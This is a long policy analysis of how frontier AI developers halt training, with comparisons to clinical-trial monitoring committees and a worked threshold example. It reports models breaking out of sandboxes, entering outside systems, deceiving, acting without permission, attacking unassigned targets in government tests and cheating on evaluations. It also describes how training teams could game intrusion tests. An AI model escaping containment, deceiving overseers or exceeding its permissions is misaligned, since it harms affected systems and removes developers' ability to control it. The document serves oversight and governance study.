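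This rule requires a halt when there is doubt. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so up to an hour could pass before anyone has to stop a model. OpenAI did not explain what happens if the three teams disagree, or what evidence would let them restart the activity.

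On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case for each run, and any one of them could veto it. The guidelines also provide for written dissent. Research leaders would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company would consider both in their performance reviews. Developers would track where they had used a model's output, for example to train or grade other models. Otherwise, a halt would leave a misaligned model's work in place elsewhere in the company.

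If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically. This solves a problem that the August rule leaves open, since a team that has not seen an alert cannot decide to stop. But an engineer could prevent the automatic pause by acknowledging the alert after 29 minutes without investigating it, so the duty to stop when in doubt is still necessary.

The guidelines are mostly aspirational. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reported that OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. The guidelines also advise developers to set blocking thresholds for how often a model recognises that it is being tested, but the article gives no figure. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had begun to implement the recommendations and expected to change them.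 In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the recommendations would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would be a great improvement on current practice.

OpenAI's safety reviews between stages, in place by November, have a safer default than an alert because a model stays at its current stage until someone approves the move. OpenAI says it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, but it does not say what result would make a model fail. It also says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so outsiders cannot tell when the group has to be involved.

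A time limit also depends on whether staff can carry out a stop. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that prevents further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not have to build their own controls.

### Anthropic's changed pledge and Google DeepMind's alerts

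Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy required it to halt training once a model crossed a set threshold, unless it was sure the model was safe. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

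An outsider checking the old pledge needed to know whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether training had stopped. Checking the new one also requires deciding whether a rival's model is comparable, which may depend on the test. The trigger in version 3.4 is also uncertain because Anthropic declines to name its decisive evaluations far in advance. The February policy added a published roadmap of planned protections and outside review of the company's risk reports, which may tell readers more about Anthropic's reasoning but do not oblige it to halt.

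Anthropic had revised an important commitment before. In 2023, it promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning tests for it, by the time it had a model at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had superseded the promise and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF, but the main version history didn't explicitly mention it. Outsiders have little reason to rely on a stopping rule that a developer can remove with so little notice.

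On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. In the same post, Dario Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic followed this rule if it published the dates on which each wait began and capability research with the model started.

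The announced 14-day wait ends on schedule, whatever the company has learned about the model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that pacing means allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. Anthropic could combine the two by treating 14 days as a minimum and listing the tests a model must pass before the wait can end. It has come closer to this with its next pretraining run, which it postponed to January and says it will postpone again if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety.

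Google DeepMind's framework relies on alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, a corporate body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves a response plan, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison. The company writes the plan for a particular model only after the alert, so outsiders cannot tell from the passage in advance whether training will stop or for how long.

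| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert rule | In force since August | Evidence needed to restart |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | Largely aspirational; partly under way | What evidence is enough |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | In force | Results that would fail a model |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | In force; earlier pause pledge removed | A firm duty to halt |
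| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted on 30 November | Evidence required when the wait ends |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Part of its 2025 framework | Activity stopped and time limit |

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published the most detailed scoring of developers' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies. The researchers took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

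They expected each framework to pair a measure of risk with a measure of protection. If the risk reached a certain level, the protection had to reach a matching level, and the company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it could not achieve that. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54%.

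Most of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting, but many were loose. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision or hold a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without defining this, a company cannot show that its stopping threshold is set at the right level.

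The researchers graded the companies' written frameworks, so a company would have scored well for a detailed framework it ignored and badly for a vague one, however careful it was in practice. They also acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it had before it removed the pause pledge. Still, the loose wording affects whether outsiders can check a promise, because a company that promised only to consider a pause has kept its word if it considers one and carries on.

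### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

Supporters of fixed thresholds worry that people reason badly under pressure. By the time a model looks dangerous, the company may have spent months and a lot of money on it, and staff can find a plausible fault in almost any test. A threshold chosen earlier forces them to explain any departure from it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI slowed the development of Astra, as its framework required, when the model appeared to be reaching the Critical cyber level. Axios suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

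Defenders of judgement reply that the tests are too weak to be the only basis for the decision. OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score on its first exploit benchmark, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. A company that mechanically followed one such number might halt a harmless model or continue with a dangerous one.

Thresholds also cover only the dangers someone thought to measure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Neither problem belongs to a tracked category, so a company relying only on those thresholds would have had no reason to cancel the release.

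These arguments support using judgement to halt more often than the thresholds require, and few supporters of thresholds would object to that. The arguments are weaker when a result has crossed a threshold and the company wants to continue anyway. The benchmark might be faulty, but the people who say so may also want to finish the model. The Women's Health Initiative's statisticians thought that written boundaries made departures from them easier to assess. A developer can get the same benefit by making a halt automatic and allowing exceptions only in writing. Before training resumed, the decision-maker would have to give reasons and evidence, and an outside reviewer would have to agree.

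### Rivals and shared thresholds

The most common objection to a binding halt is that rivals will keep going. If the most cautious company stops, it loses customers and influence, and a less cautious one may take the lead and release an equally dangerous model with weaker protections. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive used this argument to defend the February policy, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

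The competition objection has some force for public release, because withholding a model prevents less harm when customers can get the same abilities elsewhere. It is much weaker for dangers within the developer's own systems. If a model can break out of its sandbox, a rival's progress does not make the sandbox more secure, and the developer's competitive position does not help the companies the model then breaks into. A developer that wants an exception for competition should therefore limit it to risks that a rival's model has already created.

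If every developer has such an exception, each can wait for another to release something dangerous and then relax its own standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. A halt by one company can also make it easier for others to halt. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic, which already had a strong model on the market, was now in a position to hold back its next release.

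OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds for AI developers. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that they cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

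The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ at each of N positions, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

For example, suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers can calculate perplexity at every checkpoint with little compute, so it is a convenient measure for setting a limit on training.

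A model's perplexity depends on which text the developer uses and how it divides that text into tokens. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, but it calculated the figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A model could also become better at hacking through reinforcement learning without becoming better at predicting ordinary text. This may be why OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

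The proposal is far from a complete criterion. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, which indicates the kind of evidence needed to proceed. But Pachocki did not specify the first limit or its date, and Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break US antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*.

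### The York critique of safety cases

A safety case could make case-by-case judgement somewhat more disciplined, because the developer has to write down why it thinks the next step is safe. But in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York think that AI developers have adopted the name but not most of the method. They trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In industries like this, engineers begin the case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system is retired.

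Most of the AI literature, by contrast, treats a safety case as a justification written after development, when the company wants to deploy the model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which engineers consider safe because they made careful decisions throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. Tests are only one part of that argument. An AI developer has a much weaker case if it can say only that it found no problems at the end. It may produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

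They also found a published AI safety case that gave evidence for its claim that a model posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two. A warning line can lack the same kind of argument. A score of 20% on simulated intrusions justifies treating further training as safe only if the simulated networks resemble real ones, the testers tried hard enough, and the next stretch of training will not add too much ability.

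OpenAI's September guidelines answer part of the criticism by requiring a safety case before a reinforcement learning run starts, but they cover only that stage. Feakins and colleagues object to separate cases for separate stages, such as one for pretraining alone, because decisions in one stage affect the risks in the next. They do not show, however, that a lifelong safety case would work for a frontier model, and engine designers understand their product far better than AI developers understand theirs. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

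Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety cases into rigid standards, because a good case responds to its circumstances. A developer can still follow a fixed stopping rule by treating a crossed warning line as proof that its current safety case is out of date, and halting until reviewers accept a new one.

### A score of 31%

Suppose the developer in the running example had completed its criterion for the 28% line before training, as follows.

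| Part | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 28 successes on the 100 intrusion tasks at any scheduled checkpoint |
| Activity stopped | The training run, and staff use of the checkpoint with tools; sandboxed safety tests may continue |
| Time limit | 24 hours from the first complete score, after which training and staff use stop automatically |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety, who can stop the work sooner; nobody can extend the deadline |
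| Evidence to resume | The monitor catches all 59 planted break-in attempts; outside testers cannot escape the sandbox in two weeks; an outside reviewer approves the date of the next test |

At 10:00 on a Tuesday, the grading program returns a score of 31%. Training has to stop by 10:00 on Wednesday, although the score is still well below the 50% limit.

Some staff point out that a model with a true success rate of 28% would score 31% or more over a quarter of the time. They are right, but the plan allows for some false alarms to avoid false all-clears. They could run another 100 tasks on the same checkpoint, but they would have to count both sets together. If the model then completed 24, the total would be 55 out of 200, or 27.5%. The halt would stay in place because that result is much too close to the 28% threshold to show that the true rate is below it.

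The deadline matters because the model keeps improving if training continues during the discussion. If the run would double its total compute in 20 days, ten more days of training would multiply that compute by 1.5. At 6 points per doubling of compute, the expected score would rise by 6 × log₂ 1.5, or about 3.5 points, to 34.5%.

The number of planted attacks comes from a calculation like the earlier one for rare failures. A monitor that catches 95% of attacks would catch 59 in a row only 4.8% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. If it catches all 59, the developer can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of attacks like these. The attacks have to differ, because 59 copies of one attack would provide little more evidence than one.

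Even after the safeguards pass, the developer cannot return to its old testing schedule. By the next fourfold increase in compute, the score could rise 12 points, from 31% to 43%, and the 10-point allowance for better elicitation would bring it to 53%, past the 50% limit. The score can therefore rise by only 50 − 10 − 31 = 9 points, which corresponds to one and a half doublings of compute. The next test must come before compute has grown about 2.8-fold, and the developer might reasonably choose to test after one doubling.

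If the score then rises to 37%, as expected, there will be room for only half a doubling of compute. The developer would have to halt again, and could then increase compute by at most another 41% before retesting.

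## Who sees interim results and who decides

In the running example, a score of 31% stopped the training run, and the head of safety had to keep it stopped. That person works for the company that wants the model finished, and few people outside it would know the score. Drug sponsors have the same conflict of interest, so in many large trials they give the interim results to a committee of outsiders and keep them from almost everyone else, including their own staff.

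### How a data monitoring committee works

A data monitoring committee reviews a clinical trial's results while the trial is running and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop it. US regulations require one only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace guidance from 2006, strongly recommends a committee wherever volunteers risk death or serious illness.

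The sponsor usually chooses the members, who include doctors from the relevant specialty and a statistician. They should have no ongoing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors beyond their fee for serving. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong known views on the treatment. A very strict rule would exclude many of the researchers who know the subject best, because they have worked with the sponsor before. CTTI (2025), a US partnership that works to improve clinical trials, suggests that members simply disclose such minor connections.

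The committee and the sponsor agree on a charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before anyone enrols. It sets out when the committee will meet, which data it will see, who may attend and what it can recommend. It should also state that members will not redesign the trial after seeing results by treatment group, because their changes could favour one outcome.

Meetings usually begin with an open session, where the sponsor and the investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and data quality, followed by a closed session, where the members compare the treatment groups. The only other person in the closed session is the statistician who prepared the comparison. Ideally, this statistician does not work for the sponsor and takes no part in discussions about changing the trial.

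CTTI recommends that the committee be able to call extra meetings and order new analyses without telling the sponsor, because a request for a closer look at heart attacks, for example, would suggest that something was wrong. For the same reason, the committee's reports should reveal as little as possible. If the members find no problem, they may send one sentence saying that the trial should continue as designed.

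The committee only advises, and the sponsor makes the final decision. If they cannot agree, CTTI recommends that the sponsor send its decision, its reasons and the committee's written recommendation to regulators and ethics committees, which can then act on their own judgement. The FDA may also ask for the committee's meeting records once the trial is over.

### LIGHT and the AstraZeneca dispute

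The LIGHT trial tested whether the weight-loss drug naltrexone-bupropion caused heart attacks, strokes or deaths from cardiovascular disease. The drug's maker, Orexigen, could get it approved if an early look, after a quarter of the planned 378 such events, ruled out a doubling of the risk. The full trial then had to rule out a 40% increase. At the early look, 35 patients on the drug and 59 on placebo had had an event. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates in the two groups, was 0.59, so the drug appeared to cut the risk by 41%.

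The FDA approved the drug in September 2014, while the trial was still running. The interim results should have stayed confidential, but Orexigen made them public in March 2015 through a patent and a filing for investors. By the trial's halfway point, 90 patients on the drug and 102 on placebo had suffered an event, and the hazard ratio had risen to 0.88. Of these, 55 patients on the drug and 43 on placebo had their events after the earlier analysis, so the early benefit was probably luck.

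The academic leaders of the trial recommended ending it because of the disclosure, and Orexigen agreed. Patients who believed that the drug protected the heart might have left the placebo group, and their doctors might have treated them differently. Steven Nissen and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2016 that the trial ended too early to determine whether the drug raised the risk by 40%.

The dispute over AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine shows why monitors need to be able to report concerns to someone besides the sponsor. On 22 March 2021, the company announced that the vaccine had been 79% effective in its US trial, based on cases up to 17 February. The monitoring committee, which had seen later data, wrote to the company and to US officials that the vaccine was 69% to 74% effective based on those data, and that the announcement could mislead people. Soon after midnight, the US government's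 National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the committee's concern public.

Within three days, AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%, based on 190 cases instead of 141. This was two points above the committee's range and three below the original claim. The company could defend the original figure because it had planned an interim analysis with the February cut-off, but it had left out newer, less favourable data that it could have mentioned. Only people with access to the sealed results could have noticed the omission, and they could act on it because officials as well as the company would read their letter.

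### Which reasons for secrecy apply to AI

Clinical trials keep interim results confidential mainly to protect the comparison between two groups of patients. Testing an AI checkpoint involves no placebo group or volunteers who might leave, and publishing its score doesn't change how well it would later do on the same tasks. A drug sponsor can stay blind to interim results, but an AI developer can't, because its staff have to contain a dangerous model. Keeping the results from the public therefore does nothing to restrain the developer. An early score could still mislead the public, as the LIGHT trial's early results did, but the developer can reduce that risk by naming the checkpoint and giving the score's range of uncertainty.

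The developer still has to keep the test tasks out of later models' training data, but it can do that by publishing scores without the tasks.

The tasks can also leak inside the company. Suppose the training team learns which 31 of the 100 intrusion tasks the model completed, and trains it not to complete six of them. The score falls to 25%, below the 28% warning line, but the model might still complete 31 of 100 new tasks of the same kind. This can happen even if the staff only meant to fix the failures they saw. To prevent it, someone outside the training team should hold the tasks and report only the total and the general type of failure, as the independent statistician in a trial keeps the detailed results from the sponsor.

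Hazardous details are another reason for delay. If a model finds a new security flaw in a browser, the browser's maker needs the details immediately, but the public can wait until the flaw is fixed. Announcing that an unreleased model has such abilities may also encourage people to steal it, so the developer should first check how well the model is protected. Without a deadline, the developer may never publish the result, so the evaluation plan should set a latest date for telling the public.

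Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Disclosing a series of scores with the computing power used for each would show rivals how efficient the developer's methods are. Disclosing only a score and a threshold would reveal much less.

These concerns justify giving different people different amounts of information.

| Recipient | At once | Later, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reviewers and the board | All scores, transcripts and failed runs | Nothing withheld |
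| Staff training the model | Whether the score crossed a line; the general type of failure | Which test tasks the model completed |
| Outside evaluators | The same evidence as the safety reviewers, for every question they are assessing | Secrets with no bearing on those questions |
| Government | Any crossed threshold, escape or attack, with the details needed for defence | Routine scores, on request |
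| Public | Confirmation that the planned test took place | The result against the threshold and any halt, by the date in the plan; never the tasks or attack methods |

In the running example, the safety reviewers and outside evaluators would see the 31% score at 10:00 on Tuesday, as soon as the grading program finished. The government would hear about it the same day. The public might have to wait two weeks while the developer checked its security, but would then learn that the model had crossed the line and that training had stopped.

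### Proposals for sharing before and during training

Several proposals go further than current practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute has called for developers to notify regulators before large training runs. In *Time* in October 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that a developer tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, even if the model is still in development. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls for sharing safety-critical information with people in government, industry and civil society. Other developers should be among the recipients because their models might fail in the same way.

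Evaluators have focused on what they themselves need to see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Testing through a public interface would not reveal, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every internal use or how staff respond to a warning.

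In October 2026, METR described a method for finding the worst plausible behaviour of a developer's AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. To investigate incidents, METR proposed reading transcripts, interviewing employees and examining the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

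An evaluator with this much access would know far more than a data monitoring committee, and could also take more secrets to a competitor. The proposals therefore depend on strict confidentiality as well as broad access, and evaluators and developers have had the most trouble agreeing on these terms.

### What outsiders have been able to see

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee review results, and managers can veto some training runs. Outsiders had little access to unfinished models until recently. However, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given independent assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. The US and UK government institutes that test AI models also received early access to o3.

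These government arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI learn how the system worked, but customers already had the product when CAISI later attacked it. CAISI found two new flaws and built them into an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have given someone control of the computer systems the agent was using.

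For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could use the final checkpoint and a version without the usual safeguards, and read the models' unedited reasoning. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They initially had two days there and eventually got six. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

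In September 2026, Anthropic promised to host evaluators with employee-like access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's first agreements, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, were narrower.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey.

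Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's staff and can refuse requests for more information, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi wrote that this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

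The biggest gap is in access to people. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a manager is hiding a bad result is unlikely to report it to Apollo if OpenAI has to be involved.

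Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. The three had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report and knew how the company handled such requests, though they might have a grievance. thezvi also pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

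OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its agreement with Apollo lets it withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, or when sharing it is technically infeasible. Developers also worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. thezvi accepts that protecting intellectual property makes employee-like access expensive and awkward even for a well-meaning company.

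These are good reasons to start with a pilot and to protect a model's architecture, but weaker reasons to restrict conversations about safety. Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that a developer can protect its secrets in other ways. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

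Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator was less reassuring. It named the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. Members of a data monitoring committee can also accept payment from the sponsor, but only for their committee work. A group of evaluators has asked for a similar rule in AI that would bar embedded evaluators from other significant business with the companies they assess.

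### The right to publish

An evaluator who finds a serious problem can tell the developer. Whether anyone else finds out depends on the contract, and the terms vary widely.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators may publish |
|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | A post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve |
| METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and they could not independently disclose the redactions |
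| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Its own report, without results on internal-only models |
| METR at Anthropic | Its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot block; removals only in narrow categories, which METR may describe |
| SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, at Anthropic | Results that Anthropic permits it to publish |

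OpenAI's terms became more open between the summer and November, but Transluce's restriction matters a great deal for interim evaluations, because the public knows least about internal-only models. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings and could act on a serious problem, but nobody outside could tell whether it had received a warning.

Apollo's rules on interviews may also cause trouble, because it cannot publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, so readers would know that evidence was missing but not what it was.

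Evaluators may not use their formal rights, because those who need developers to invite them to future projects have a reason to avoid conflict. In its report on four companies' internal AI agents, METR disclosed that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that this affected which redactions it challenged. It had also offered the companies the option of leaving the project silently. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, but did not assess whether omitting it was appropriate.

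OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings from a pre-release version 25 days later, on 28 September, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, without being asked, by tampering with software those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs.

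OpenAI's own honeypot test had given the opposite result: GPT-5.6 Sol often went after forbidden targets, and Astra never did. The two tests used different tasks, so both results may be correct, but a reader who knew only OpenAI's would have thought Astra much safer in this respect. AISI's results do not show how often Astra would attack with its filters on, and the delay in publishing them does not show that anyone suppressed them. Still, the first customers had to decide whether to use Astra before they could see AISI's results. If an evaluator completes a test before release, its agreement with the developer should let it publish at least a short summary on the day of release.

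### Adviser, veto-holder or regulator

An outside adviser is the easiest of the three to introduce. Advisers can work inside the company, see results within hours and change their minds without a legal process. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a similar role for outside assessors, who are meant to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. But in medicine, sponsors have a reason to follow their committee's advice, because they will eventually need approval from a regulator, who can learn that they ignored it. An AI developer that rejects an evaluator's advice may have little to fear unless the disagreement is published.

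*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or provides meaningful oversight. Whether METR expands its work in this area depends partly on whether governments require developers to give access.

Giving an outside evaluator a veto would solve the problem of ignored advice. It would also give a small private group power over a product worth billions of dollars, and the developer would have a strong incentive to choose a lenient evaluator. Evaluators that already hesitate to challenge a redaction might hesitate far more to stop a release. A veto would be easier to defend if it only let the evaluator block training from restarting after a model crosses a warning line. The developer would also have to appoint the evaluator for a fixed term, so that it could not replace one that said no.

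A regulator has the strongest claim to the final decision, because it does not depend on the developer for future contracts and can represent people who never agreed to the risk. The FDA can stop a trial by placing it on hold. CAISI and AISI, by contrast, have tested OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, which give them no power to order a halt. A regulator with that power would still need staff who understand frontier models, and it could not review every checkpoint in time. Similarly, the FDA warns in its draft that a monitoring committee may not have time to meet during a short trial, and it suggests planned pauses before the dose goes up. A developer could schedule a pause before each large increase in compute.

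The three roles can work together. The developer would stop training automatically at the warning line, an embedded evaluator would examine the evidence, and training would resume only if the evaluator agreed. If they could not agree within, say, a week, both would send their reasons to the regulator, and training would stay halted until the regulator decided. Until a regulator has that power, CTTI's rule for disagreements is the most useful part of the medical system to copy. A developer that overrules its evaluators would send their written advice and its own reasons to the government, and could not prevent the evaluators from telling the public that they had been overruled.

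## How the halts of 2026 were disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, postponed or held back work on their most capable models at least six times in 2026. Nobody outside the company could see most of these halts. Outsiders learned of some halts within days and of others only after months.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's tests | Mythos | Anthropic's pretraining |
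|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest run, until 28 August | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days | A release planned for October | Some cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | General release, February to June | The start of a run, November to January |
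| What went on | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Break-out tests by AI agents | Plans for more training on the same base model | Other tests and training | Internal use; partner access from April | Smaller-scale research; product releases |
| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra was at the Critical level | A model reached the internet | Deception; acting without permission | Models entered outside systems | Skill at exploiting software flaws | No specific incident |
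| Rule beforehand | In part | For the affected run only | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| When outsiders learned | 18 August | Within a week | 28 September | 31 August; more on 26 October | April | 26 October; more on 30 November |
| Evidence published | New safeguards | Kinds of flaw found, one of them by name | Two failings, described in words | Outline of the incidents | Account of its abilities | Reasons only |
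| What allowed resumption | More evidence of alignment; no pass mark | Repairs and better monitoring; no pass mark | Nothing; OpenAI dropped this version | No test known | No test known | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Who could verify it | People with internal access | People with internal access | Anyone | The testing partner, in part | Anyone, for general release | People with internal access |

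OpenAI's two pauses were the only halts that a published rule covered even in part. The company's framework required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level, but not a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. By September the company also had its alert rule, which covered the run that had gone wrong but not all the other runs the company stopped. In the remaining cases, managers seem to have decided without a fixed trigger. They may have decided well, but if no rule obliges a company to halt, outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it found no danger or found one and carried on.

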